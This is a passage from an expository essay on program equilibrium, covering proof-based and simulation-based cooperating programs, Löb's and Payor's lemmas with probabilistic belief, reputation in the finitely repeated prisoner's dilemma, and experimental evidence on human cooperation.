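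- Each program's search limit must increase with the length of its opponent's code, and at a fast enough rate.
- Each program must cooperate whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation exists within the limit.

The theorem guarantees that some limit is large enough, but an agent still has to find the proof in time. Critch and colleagues assume for simplicity that programs try every string of characters in alphabetical order. An alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10^100 strings of only 50 characters, so this method is hopeless in practice. Real proof-checking software searches more efficiently, and Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for it too. Someone can also write the proofs beforehand. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes work in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, including an automated pipeline for writing cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

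It is less clear whether the more elaborate programs still work under the limit. Barasz and colleagues believe that all their theorems hold for bounded programs with suitable settings. Eight years later, Critch and colleagues were unsure whether existing results in logic were enough to show this.

A greater practical difficulty is that many AI agents are large neural networks. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will output.

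### A small chance in place of a proof

An agent can run its opponent's program even when nobody can prove anything about that program. But if two agents each run the other, the simulations can go on forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a simple way to stop this regress. Its program cooperates with a small probability ε without running the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

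Suppose both owners submit this program. A's program will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on, but each run has a probability ε of cooperating without simulating the other program. When one does, the run above it copies the cooperation, as does every run above that, up to A's original program. Oesterheld compares this to tit-for-tat, with each level of simulation as a round.

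To see whether B's owner could do better with another program, let q be the probability that B's program cooperates with A's. B's program gets the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't arrange to cooperate in one and defect in the other. A's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the standard payoffs, a firm starts from 1, gains 2 if the other side cooperates and gives up 1 if its own side does. B's average payoff is therefore

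1 − q + 2[ε + (1 − ε)q] = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

B's expected payoff increases with q as long as ε is below one half, so B does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2. If B always defects, A's program still cooperates with probability ε, and B earns 1 + 2ε.

| ε | B's payoff if it always cooperates | B's payoff if it always defects | Average nested simulations between two such programs |
|---|---|---|---|
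| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.02 | 99 |
| 0.00001 | 2 | 1.00002 | 99,999 |

The last column is (1 − ε)/ε, or about 1/ε when ε is small. When ε is 0.00001, the programs go through about 100,000 levels on average before one of them cooperates outright, and one time in a hundred they go through more than 460,000.

This 0.00001 is the probability that A's program cooperates without checking, and A's owner can set it freely. The program contains no estimate of B's trustworthiness. It doesn't need a proof or high confidence that B will cooperate, because it runs B's code to find out. The small chance of unconditional cooperation plays the same role here as Löb's theorem does for FairBot.

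Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. The owner can reduce this risk only by running more simulations. Suppose the owner loses a millionth of a unit per simulation and one opponent in 100 always defects. With an ε of 0.01, the owner then loses about 0.0002 per game, half from simulations and half from being exploited. With an ε of 0.00001, the loss is about 0.1, nearly all from simulations. Even an ε of 0.1 would be better, with a loss of about 0.001.

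Filan finds the long back-and-forth wasteful. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler (software that turns source code into a runnable program) could detect that every level copies the one below and return "cooperate" at once. Critch and colleagues argue that proof can take less computation than simulation if the hypotheses most likely to end such loops early are tested first. For opaque programs, though, simulation may be the only option.

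### Do the two kinds of program cooperate?

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that if one owner submits FairBot and the other submits the simulation program, both programs cooperate. The proof again uses Löb's theorem. FairBot is defined to cooperate if there is a proof that the simulation program cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulation program, since it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's action. A proof that the simulation program cooperates would therefore make it true that it cooperates, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, and so the simulation program cooperates too.

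The variant that searches for "if I cooperate, my opponent will too" also cooperates with both of them. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the others.

PrudentBot requires a proof that its opponent defects against a constant defector, but the simulation program cooperates with probability ε even against a constant defector. Oesterheld therefore adjusts PrudentBot to accept an opponent that defects in that case with probability at least θ. PrudentBot then cooperates with the simulation program only if θ is no higher than 1 − ε. If ε is 0.00001, PrudentBot cooperates when θ is 99.999 per cent but defects when θ is 99.9999 per cent.

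### Three or more programs

Oesterheld's program simulates only one opponent. If it had to simulate two, each simulation would start an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. That is more than one whenever ε is below one half, so the simulations could multiply faster than they stop.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving each program a long list of random numbers. If the first number is below ε, the program acts at once. Otherwise it removes that number and runs all the programs with the shortened list. Because the simulated programs share the list, they all stop at the same point. The programs can also use results from several steps back, as in a repeated game. They need to store and reuse earlier results, since otherwise the average running time is infinite for small ε.

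If every player's program reads the same public list, the programs can support in equilibrium any payoffs the players could reach together, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it to. If each program has only its own private list, some of these equilibria disappear.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the loss with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If the first pirate alone tries to run off with the gold, he gets 14 and the others get nothing. The others can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, who enforces a split of 9 each. With a public list, the threat of the lawyer deters the first pirate from defecting. With private lists, he can defect at random with probability 3/4. Each of the others then sees him defect in three-quarters of his own simulations, independently of the other. Both therefore hire the lawyer in only 9/16 of cases,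 and the first pirate earns 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting instead, he still earns about 10.66, so he gains by cheating either way.

Private lists are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The database game meets this condition, because each clean half adds 2 to both firms' payoffs whatever happens to the other half. For other games, Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulation-based program without shared random numbers can match everything copy-checking achieves. Exactly which outcomes such programs can achieve is still an open question.

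Shared randomness requires some of the agreement between owners that simulation was supposed to make unnecessary. Filan objects that there are many public sources of random numbers and that owners might not pick the same one. Oesterheld accepts that this is a drawback of the newer method. If the owners choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, but the results based on repeated games no longer apply.

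### What counts as robust?

Researchers designed all these programs to be more robust than CliqueBot, but Oesterheld says in the 2026 interview that the field has no formal definition of robustness. Even "robust program equilibrium", the phrase in his own paper's title, isn't a solution concept as Nash equilibrium is. When he and his co-authors presented their later work at a conference, a game theorist told them he found the lack of a definition strange.

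One natural definition would require a program to respond only to its opponent's behaviour, not its wording. But Filan points out that CliqueBot and a copy with an extra space behave differently, because each cooperates with its own copies and defects against the other's. A program that treated them differently could therefore still meet the definition. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem for simulation-based programs with a definition that builds up from simpler ones, but it doesn't cover programs that search for proofs.

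It is also unclear how a robust program should treat a partner that cooperates 95 per cent of the time. The simulation program cooperates with such a partner slightly more than 95 per cent of the time, but FairBot never does, because it can't prove that the partner will cooperate.

### If the code shown is not the code that runs

Critch and colleagues specify that every agent carries a valid copy of its own source code. Suppose B's owner shows A the code for FairBot but runs a program that always defects. A's FairBot proves that the program it was shown will cooperate, so it cooperates. B earns 3 and A earns 0. The same deception works against the simulation program, because it simulates the code it was shown. If both owners can cheat this way unnoticed, each has an incentive to do so, and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

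Now suppose that A's owner can't cheat and assigns probability p to B's machine running the FairBot it shows. Otherwise, the machine runs a constant defector. Submitting FairBot earns A an average of 2p, while submitting a constant defector earns 1 in either case. FairBot is therefore at least as good when p is one half or more, and at 99.999 per cent it earns an average of 1.99998. An even chance that B's code is genuine is enough because B's program responds to A's. When A was sure only that B would cooperate whatever A did, no credence was high enough to make cooperation pay in a single prisoner's dilemma.

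## Does cooperation by proof survive when proof becomes high probability?

FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and an agent dealing with a large neural network will rarely find one. A natural way to relax FairBot is to let it cooperate whenever its credence that its opponent will cooperate exceeds a threshold p, such as 99.999 per cent. In logical notation, □X then means "the agent's credence in X is above p" instead of "X is provable".

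Two relaxed FairBots both cooperate if each is confident that the other will cooperate, but both defect if each is certain that the other will defect. Their predictions are correct in either case. Löb's theorem ruled out mutual defection when the programs searched for proofs, but the theorem fails when high probability replaces proof.

Demski (2023), in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, argues that agents that work with probabilities avoid a problem created by Löb's theorem, but also can't use the theorem to reach cooperation. The theorem implies that a consistent proof system can't prove that everything it proves is true, so a proof-based agent can't fully trust a successor that uses the same axioms.

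### Where Löb's argument breaks

If X → Y and X are both provable, so is Y. Logicians call this rule distribution. It doesn't hold for credences above a threshold, because the doubts about the two premises can add up. An agent with credence p in each premise is guaranteed only a credence of at least 2p − 1 in Y. Suppose A is 99.999 per cent sure that its message reached B, and 99.999 per cent sure that B will switch if the message arrived. A may then be only 99.998 per cent sure that B will switch, which is below the 99.999 per cent threshold.

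Löb's proof uses distribution more than once, so the credence it guarantees drops as the proof proceeds. This loss alone might not break the proof, because the steps that an agent can prove add almost no doubt, and the proof could start with a margin. Suppose A can prove "if my doubt about X is at most a, then X is true". The self-referring sentence L in Löb's proof then becomes "if my doubt about L is at most b, then X", with b slightly smaller than a to leave room for the extra doubts.

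To complete the argument, A has to prove that X follows whenever its doubt about L is at most b. It can prove only that X follows whenever that doubt is at most b − f, for some small positive f. The gap arises when A goes from being confident of L to being confident that it is confident of L, because an agent whose doubt is at most b − f can be sure only that its doubt is at most some slightly larger number. The proof requires f to be zero, but f can only be made arbitrarily small.

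No cleverer proof can close this gap, because Löb's theorem is false when provability is replaced by credence above 99.999 per cent. A sensible agent can prove that its credence that 0 = 1 is not above 99.999 per cent. It can therefore prove "if my credence that 0 = 1 is above 99.999 per cent, then 0 = 1", because an if–then claim with a false first half is true. If Löb's theorem applied, the agent could then prove that 0 = 1. The same argument doesn't work for provability, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent proof system can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1.

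### What an agent can know about its own credences

An agent that reasons about its own confidence must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, and this can produce paradoxes. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, which announced a result by Paul Christiano and his co-authors, gives the example of a sentence W: "You assign W a probability below 30 per cent."

If the agent always knows its exact credences, no credence in W is stable. If its credence is below 30 per cent, W is true, and the agent can see this and should be certain of W. If its credence is 30 per cent or more, W is false, and the agent should assign W zero credence.

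Christiano's solution is to give the agent slightly less self-knowledge. If its credence in X lies strictly between two numbers a and b, the agent is certain that it does:

a < P(X) < b ⟹ P(a < P(X) < b) = 1.

The agent can then know its credence to within 0.00001, or any smaller margin, but it need not know the exact value. Its credence in W is exactly 30 per cent, but it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this credence is very slightly below 30 per cent. A fixed-point theorem shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but gives no method for computing one.

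An agent with a threshold of 99.999 per cent can therefore tell whether its credence is above or below the threshold, unless the two are exactly equal.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found another way to reach cooperation, without the step that requires exact self-knowledge. His lemma is that if □(□X → X) → X is provable, then X is provable. For ordinary proofs, the lemma needs only distribution and necessitation, the rule that □X is provable whenever X is.

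1. X → (□X → X). If X is true, then any if–then claim that ends in X is true.
2. □X → □(□X → X). This follows from step 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□X → X) → X. This is the lemma's assumption.
4. □X → X. This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. □(□X → X). Step 4 is now provable, so necessitation applies to it.
6. X. This follows from steps 3 and 5.

Löb's theorem starts from a different assumption, □X → X, and its proof needs the extra sentence L. Critch (2023), in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, estimates that avoiding the theorem shortens the proof from about 18 lines of logic to about six.

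In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch says a group cooperates when everyone in it does, and calls the group trustworthy if it cooperates whenever it verifies that it will. A group that cooperates is therefore trustworthy, so a group that verifiably cooperates is verifiably trustworthy. Now assume that verifying the group's trustworthiness is enough to make it cooperate. Then verifying that it will cooperate is also enough, so the group is trustworthy. Since this argument is a proof, the group is verifiably trustworthy, and by the assumption it cooperates.

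Suppose a courier firm joins the wholesaler and the shops, and all three have agents. Let E be the claim that all three agents cooperate, and let □E mean that each agent's proof system proves E. Let G be the claim □E → E, which can be read as "the group is trustworthy". In Critch's setup, each agent cooperates if its system proves G. If all three systems prove G, all three agents cooperate, so □G → E. This is what the lemma assumes, so E is provable.

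A commenter on Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) points out that the rule resembles an assurance contract, which takes effect only if everyone signs. People are more willing to sign such a contract than to donate unconditionally, and if everyone signs, the project gets its money.

### A weaker rule is enough

Credences don't obey distribution, so step 2 seems to fail for them. But Demski noticed that the step needs only a weaker rule: if X → Y is *provable*, then □X → □Y is provable.

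High probability can satisfy this rule. If X → Y is provable, Y is true whenever X is, so a coherent agent's credence in Y is at least as high as its credence in X. For example, A must be at least as sure that B will switch by one o'clock as that B will switch by midnight. In Payor's proof, Y is □X → X, which step 1 derives from X by logic alone, so the agent is at least as confident of □X → X as it is of X. Necessitation also holds, because the agent assigns probability 1 to anything provable, and 1 is above the threshold. The other steps don't change.

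The proof works for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1. Agents with a threshold of 1 per cent cooperate as surely as agents with a threshold of 99.999 per cent, because by the end both have proved that everyone will cooperate and are certain of it.

Demski wasn't satisfied that his axioms were reasonable. He assumed that the system itself can prove two facts about its credences: that anything provable has probability 1, and that if X → Y is provable, Y is at least as probable as X. An agent could satisfy both by assigning probability 1 to everything, including falsehoods. To exclude this, Demski suggested adding that anything disprovable has probability 0, and that probabilities follow the usual addition rule,

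P(X) + P(Y) = P(X and Y) + P(X or Y).

He could not say whether the enlarged set is consistent, given sentences such as "my credence in this sentence is below one half". Demski's proof requires the agent to know the rules that its credences follow, but Christiano's result covers only what an agent knows about the values of its credences.

### A separate threshold for each agent

In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to settle the question by proving the lemma inside Christiano's system, which is known to be consistent. Kumar also gave each agent its own threshold, which suits agents with different amounts to lose.

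Let e be the highest threshold in the group, say 99.999 per cent, and let □E now mean that the credence in E is above e. Each agent cooperates if its credence in G (the statement □E → E) is above its own threshold. If the credence in G is above e, it is above every agent's threshold, so they all cooperate. Therefore □G → E, and Payor's lemma gives E. The same argument works for any number of agents.

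In Kumar's summary, a group cooperates when the evidence that it will cooperate exceeds every member's threshold. This principle is sensible, but it describes the theorem loosely, because the proof uses no observations of the partners. The agents become certain of cooperation because they can prove which rules they all follow. Kumar also notes that no program could compute the credences in his system.

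### The sentence with probability 1

Kumar's proof assumes that a claim has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it, an assumption he calls syntactic-probabilistic correspondence. Demski objected in a comment on Kumar's post that this is false in Christiano's system. His counterexample is the sentence "P(this sentence) < 1".

Suppose a sentence states that the agent's credence in it is below 1, and the agent's credence in it is 0.9. By the reflection principle, the agent is certain that its credence is below 0.95, and therefore certain that it is below 1. But that is what the sentence states, so the agent's credence in it should be 1. The same argument excludes every other value below 1, so the credence must be exactly 1. The sentence is then false, and according to Demski it isn't provable either. The agent is certain of a falsehood, although it has broken none of the system's rules.

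This affects Kumar's proof because he often shows that a claim has probability 1 and then treats it as provable. To argue for necessitation, he starts from a provable X, uses reflection to show that □X has probability 1, and concludes that □X is provable. Demski's sentence shows that the last step is invalid.

Kumar added a note to the post in October 2024. He wrote that its framing was "somewhat confused" and that readers should not take it literally, though he still stood by some of its core intuitions.

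A conclusion close to Kumar's follows from the reflection principle alone. Suppose the agents share one probability assignment, which gives probability 1 to the claim that they all follow Kumar's rules.

- If their credence in E is above e, their credence in G is above e too, because E implies G. By reflection they are certain that this is so, and hence certain that everyone will cooperate. Their credence in E is therefore 1.
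- If their credence in E is below e, they are certain that □E is false. G then has probability 1, since it is an if–then claim with a false first half. So they are again certain that everyone will cooperate, which contradicts a credence below e.

Their credence in E must therefore be either 1 or exactly e. If it is 1, their credence in G is also 1, and agents that really follow the rules cooperate. If it is exactly e, the argument guarantees nothing, because the agents can't tell whether they have reached their threshold.

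### Agents that only probably cooperate

In all these versions, an agent always cooperates when its condition is met. But real agents can crash or misread instructions, so a commenter on Kumar's post considered agents that cooperate only with some probability when the condition is met.

Let x, y and z be lower limits on the credence that each of the three agents will cooperate when its condition is met. The doubts about the agents add up, so the credence that all three cooperate is above w = x + y + z − 2. The commenter applies Payor's lemma to the claim "the credence in E is above w" instead of to E itself, and the lemma shows that this claim is provable.

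If all three limits are 0.99999, w is 0.99997. If they are 0.9, w is 0.7, and if they are two-thirds, w is zero. The commenter conceded that w might be quite small, but was surprised to get any cooperation from such agents.

Demski replied that there is a big difference between proving E and proving that the credence in E is high. If Peano arithmetic proves that three agents cooperate, and it is right about such matters, they cooperate. A proof that their credence in cooperation is above 0.99997 gives an owner reason to expect cooperation only if the agents' probability estimates are accurate. If they are, an agent in the assurance game could risk a loss about 33,000 times the gain. But if its partners crash once in a hundred jobs while the group's estimate is once in 100,000, the agent will lose money by relying on the proof, even though the proof is valid.

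### What must still be certain

Demski's and Kumar's versions require a proof that each agent follows its rule. The threshold applies to the agents' beliefs about cooperation, but they remain certain about each other's programs. The commenter's version requires a similar proof that each agent will probably cooperate when its condition is met.

The lemma does not need this certainty, though. Let r be the claim that the group follows its rules, □G → E. Steps 1 and 2 of Payor's proof are pure logic and show that □E → □G. If r is true, then □E implies □G, which implies E, so r implies G. An agent's credence in G is then at least as high as its credence in r. So if all the agents follow their rules, and each is more than 99.999 per cent sure that they all do, each is confident enough of G to cooperate without anyone having to prove r.

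This still doesn't make cooperating a good bet for A. A cooperates because it is confident that B follows the rules, but B will cooperate only if B is equally confident about A. A therefore has to consider what B believes about A, what B believes A believes about B, and so on, as in the two generals' problem. Common p-belief solves this problem here too. If it is common 99.999 per cent belief that everyone follows the rules, and the agents' thresholds are slightly lower than that, each agent can be at least 99.998 per cent sure that everyone will cooperate.

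### Cooperating with a known defector

The probabilistic rule has a more serious fault. Suppose the courier firm's agent always defects, and the wholesaler's agent A knows this. A's credence in E is zero, so A is certain that the group isn't confident of E. G is again an if–then claim with a false first half, and A assigns it probability 1. That is above any threshold, so A cooperates with a partner it knows will defect and gets the worst payoff in the prisoner's dilemma.

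An agent that requires proof doesn't make this mistake. To prove G when E is certainly false, it would have to prove that the group's systems never prove E. For a single shared system, this amounts to the system proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem prevents. The discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) makes a similar point about a two-player version, where showing that the program defects against a constant defector requires assuming that the proof system is consistent.

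Löb's theorem keeps the proof-based rule safe. If all the agents use the same system, a proof of □E → E yields a proof of E, so an agent that acts on a proof of trustworthiness acts only when cooperation is provable. In the discussion of Critch's post, a commenter proves that the two-player version is never exploited. The proof uses full distribution and the step from "provable" to "provably provable", and neither holds for credences above a fixed threshold. Payor's lemma restores cooperation without Löb's theorem, but it doesn't restore this protection.

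A's owner could also require A's credence in E to be above the threshold before A cooperates. A would then defect against a known defector. But if every agent had this requirement, mutual defection would again be consistent, because agents that all expected defection would defect, making their expectations correct.

Conditional probability looks like a better way to express trustworthiness. A could ask how likely cooperation is *given* that the group is confident of it. But when A is already certain that the group isn't confident, almost any answer is compatible with the rest of its beliefs. Commenters on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* ran into the same difficulty. One described an agent that can take 5 or choose a gamble that pays 10 with about 90 per cent probability. The agent is certain that it will take the 5, and it believes that if it gambled, it would probably get nothing. The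 commenter found nothing in Christiano's rules to exclude this combination of beliefs, and because the agent never gambles, it never discovers its mistake.

### A rule for one game

Demski returned to the subject in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (November 2025), where he calls □X "belief", □X → X "reliability" and □(□X → X) "trust". Löb's theorem makes trust and belief equivalent, which he takes as a sign that the theorem can't apply to probabilities. A person can think their belief about X is very probably accurate and still give X a low probability.

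Demski also objects that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile. An agent that considers two proof systems almost certainly sound shouldn't care much which of them its partner uses, yet the choice can determine whether two programs cooperate. Payor's lemma seems to him much better suited to uncertainty.

So far, however, Payor's lemma has produced a rule only for games in which somebody has already defined "cooperate". Löb's theorem supports a more general procedure, in which an agent looks for provable consequences of each available action and takes the action with the best consequence it can find. Demski tried to construct a counterpart from Payor's lemma. When □ means provability, the two procedures are closely related, but that relationship depends on Löb's theorem and does not hold for probabilities. Demski did not yet have a procedure to recommend for the probabilistic case.

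A general procedure would also need to choose its goals carefully, because Payor's lemma works for any X, good or bad. Three agents that *defect* whenever they are confident of "if we are confident that everyone will defect, everyone will" prove that they all defect. A commenter on Demski's post calls acting on a belief in this way harmful fatalism when the outcome is bad.

### Fairness and betrayal

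*Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) gives a simpler argument for two players, using a condition Payor suggested. B betrays A if B defects even though there is a proof that A will cooperate. A fair player cooperates if it can prove that its opponent won't betray it.

A fair player never betrays anyone. If A can prove that B will cooperate, it can prove that B won't betray it, since betrayal involves defecting. A therefore cooperates. If A knows that B is fair too, it knows that B won't betray it, so it cooperates. B reasons in the same way.

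This argument also works when high probability replaces proof, provided that the players can still prove that they are both fair. If A is more than 99.999 per cent sure that B will cooperate, A is at least as sure that B won't betray it. The argument needs only Demski's weaker rule and necessitation.

With proofs, the new definition of fairness describes the same behaviour as FairBot, as *Is there only one FairBot?* (2026) notes. Proving this takes Löb's theorem, so the equivalence doesn't carry over to credences. Two agents with the new rule cooperate, while two relaxed FairBots might cooperate or defect. In May 2026, *Payor's Lemma*, an explanatory page on LessWrong, the forum where most of this work appeared, still described a probabilistic version as only a possibility.

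The new rule doesn't solve the problem of the known defector. If B always defects, B betrays A whenever A is confident that A will cooperate. A therefore cooperates only if it is confident that it is *not* confident that it will cooperate, which is a paradox much like W. Under the reflection principle, A's credence that it will cooperate can be neither above nor below the threshold, so with a threshold of 99.999 per cent, A must be exactly 99.999 per cent sure that it will cooperate with an agent it knows will defect.

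## When does a little doubt help cooperation?

In the electronic mail game, a small doubt about whether a message arrived could stop two agents from acting together. But if two self-interested agents play the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, complete certainty about each other rules out cooperation, and a small doubt can restore it.

### Unravelling from the last round

Suppose the wholesaler's agent A and the shops' agent B have a new batch of data to clean every night for exactly 1,000 nights. Each agent acts only to maximize its own firm's total payoff.

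1. On night 1,000, there is no later night on which B could reward or punish A. Defecting earns A one unit more whatever B does, so A defects. B defects for the same reason.
2. On night 999, both agents know that they will defect on night 1,000 whatever happens now. Cooperating can't earn them anything later, so they defect.
3. The same reasoning applies to night 998, then to night 997, and so on back to the first night.

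This argument is called backward induction. It leaves each firm with 1,000 when it could have had 2,000. Step 2 works only if each agent knows that the other is rational and self-interested, and each earlier night needs another layer of such knowledge. Common knowledge supplies all the layers at once. (If the number of rounds is open-ended, the argument has no last round to start from.)

### One chance in 100,000

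*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) changes one assumption by having A assign a small probability d to B being committed to tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies A's last move. Otherwise, B is self-interested. If d is 0.00001, A is 99.999 per cent sure that B would betray A for one extra unit. The model does not require B to have any doubt about A.

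If a self-interested B defects while A is cooperating, it reveals that it isn't committed to tit-for-tat. Both agents then reason by backward induction and defect until the end. B therefore has a reason to protect its reputation for playing tit-for-tat, even though A thinks B is unlikely to be committed to it.

The proof is easier to follow if we subtract 1 from every payoff. The payoffs become 2, 1, 0 and −1, and mutual defection earns 0. Let n be the number of rounds left.

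1. Once it is common knowledge that B is self-interested, both agents defect and earn 0 for the rest of the game.
2. If A defects in one round, B defects in the next. Tit-for-tat does so by definition, and a self-interested B that cooperated would give itself away.
3. A can cooperate until B defects and then defect for good. This earns A at least n if B is committed to tit-for-tat and loses at most 1 if it isn't, so A can count on at least dn − 1. If A has just defected, it must first accept a round of retaliation, and can count on at least d(n − 1) − 2.
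4. A self-interested B can choose to play tit-for-tat. A does at least as well against this as against B's equilibrium strategy, and tit-for-tat never finishes more than 3 behind its opponent. B can therefore count on at least d(n − 1) − 5.
5. Suppose A has just cooperated and B is thinking of defecting. That would earn B at most 2 now and nothing later. If B cooperates, it loses at most 1 now and can count on at least d(n − 2) − 5 later. Cooperating is better if d(n − 2) − 6 is more than 2, which means that n is more than 8/d + 2.

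When d is 0.00001, a self-interested B behaves exactly like tit-for-tat while more than 800,002 rounds remain. A therefore learns nothing from watching B and stays 99.999 per cent sure that B is self-interested.

A still has a reason to cooperate. If it defects once and then returns to cooperating, it earns 2 and then −1, for a total of 1, whereas two rounds of cooperation would have earned it 2. Kreps and colleagues show that these losses limit A to fewer than 9/d + 2 defections in the early part of the game, each of which disrupts cooperation for at most two rounds. With the final phase included, the number of rounds in which either agent defects is at most 26/d + 6.

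This limit holds in every sequential equilibrium, where each agent does the best it can at every point given its beliefs, and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Some of these equilibria are worse than others for both agents. If we exclude every equilibrium for which another is better for one agent and no worse for the other, all defection falls within the last 8/d + 3 rounds.

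| Probability that B is committed to tit-for-tat | Most rounds with a defection, in any equilibrium | Final rounds that may contain defection, in the better equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 266 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 2,606 | 803 |
| 0.001 | 26,006 | 8,003 |
| 0.00001 | 2,600,006 | 800,003 |

Neither limit depends on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the agents cooperate nearly all the time. But when d is 0.00001, the general limit does not guarantee any cooperation in a game of fewer than about 2.6 million rounds. To guarantee cooperation in half the rounds, the game must last 5.2 million rounds, and for 99 per cent it must last 260 million. At a thousand rounds a day, 2.6 million rounds would take about seven years, but two programs playing 100 rounds a second would finish in just over seven hours.

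These are upper limits on defection, and Kreps and colleagues point out that they are loose. With slightly different payoffs, their formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even when A is certain that B plays tit-for-tat, although A should then defect only in the last round.

### Committed to what?

The main weakness of this explanation is that the result depends on what A thinks B might be committed to. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the right commitment, however unlikely, can support almost any outcome. In a long enough two-player game, the agents' average payoffs can come arbitrarily close to any feasible pair that gives each agent more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it.

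In the database game, that covers any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1, including the lopsided deal that copy-checking programs could support, in which B always cooperates and A cooperates only three times in five. If each agent thinks the other might be committed to this pattern, and to defecting forever after any departure from it, then two self-interested agents have an equilibrium in which they follow the pattern for most of a long game.

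The commitment also affects how long the game must be. Suppose B might be committed, with probability 0.00001, to cooperating until A defects and then defecting for good. Working backwards from the last round gives an equilibrium in which both agents cooperate until only 34 rounds remain. From then on, a self-interested B sometimes defects at random. Each time B might have defected but didn't, A becomes more confident that B is committed, and A's credence reaches one half with three rounds to go. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the agents cooperate in at least the first 966.

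However, with this commitment, constant defection is also an equilibrium in any game of up to 100,000 rounds. If A expects a self-interested B to defect at once, A almost certainly loses 1 by cooperating in the first round, and the small chance that B is committed doesn't outweigh that loss.

If the possible commitment is to tit-for-tat, constant defection stops being an equilibrium once the game has at least three rounds. Suppose both agents were expected to defect throughout. A self-interested B could cooperate in the first round, losing 1, and A would conclude that B was committed to tit-for-tat. A would then cooperate in the second round so that B would cooperate in the third. B could defect in the second round, as tit-for-tat would after A's first defection, and earn 2. Because tit-for-tat resumes cooperation after the other agent cooperates, B can build a reputation for it even after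 A has defected.

Fudenberg and Maskin suggest judging each equilibrium by the kind of commitment it needs. Cooperation based on tit-for-tat does well by that standard. Kreps and colleagues call the strategy simple and natural, and note that it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournament of programs for the prisoner's dilemma. It is harder to see why anyone would build an agent that insists on working every night while its partner takes two nights off in five. Judged this way, the theory depends on which kinds of player exist, which experiments can help to establish.

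### What people do

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the theory by varying people's doubt about their partners. Their subjects played 20 games of ten rounds, and in some groups they might face a computer that played tit-for-tat. A literature review in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) gives the results. People cooperated most when the chance of meeting the computer was 50 per cent. When it was 0.1 per cent, they cooperated about as much as people who faced only human partners. By the end of the session, more than 60 per cent in each of these groups cooperated in the first round and fewer than 10 per cent in the last.

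The theory predicts the early cooperation and late defection, but the 0.1 per cent chance of facing a computer can't explain them, because the group without computers behaved in much the same way. Subjects seem to have already had larger doubts about their partners. In another group, subjects changed partners every round and so couldn't build reputations, yet some kept cooperating through all 200 rounds. Andreoni and Miller concluded that the population contains a significant number of altruists, and that cooperative reputations are "well-deserved".

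Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, varied the payoffs and the number of rounds. To measure how well each game favours cooperation, they used the cooperation threshold against a partner that either cooperates until betrayed or always defects. Each subject played one version of the game up to 30 times.

| Game | Threshold | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
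|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rounds, easy payoffs | 0.19 | 79.7% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| Four rounds, easy payoffs | 0.41 | 49.0% | 45.2% | 3.8% |
| Eight rounds, difficult payoffs | 0.41 | 49.3% | 57.1% | 4.0% |
| Four rounds, difficult payoffs | 1.00 | 29.1% | 19.5% | 3.2% |

Two of the games have the same threshold although one is twice as long, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two. A longer game therefore seems to encourage cooperation by making it more valuable, not by making backward induction harder.

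Cooperation unravelled with experience, but slowly. In the eight-round game with easy payoffs, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for a first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues also fitted a learning model to each subject and used it to simulate much longer experience. In simulations of that eight-round game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent. Removing the most cooperative subjects from the simulations had only a limited effect, so a few committed cooperators probably don't explain most of the cooperation.

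Other experiments suggest that reputation is only part of the explanation. In one described in the review, Cox and colleagues (2015) showed some players how their partners had behaved in an earlier experiment. Cooperation rose, even though this information should have removed much of the doubt on which reputations depend. Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. About 40 per cent never defected first, even when this lost them a lot of money. If so many people are conditional cooperators, A's doubt about a human partner should be nearer 40 per cent than 0.001 per cent.

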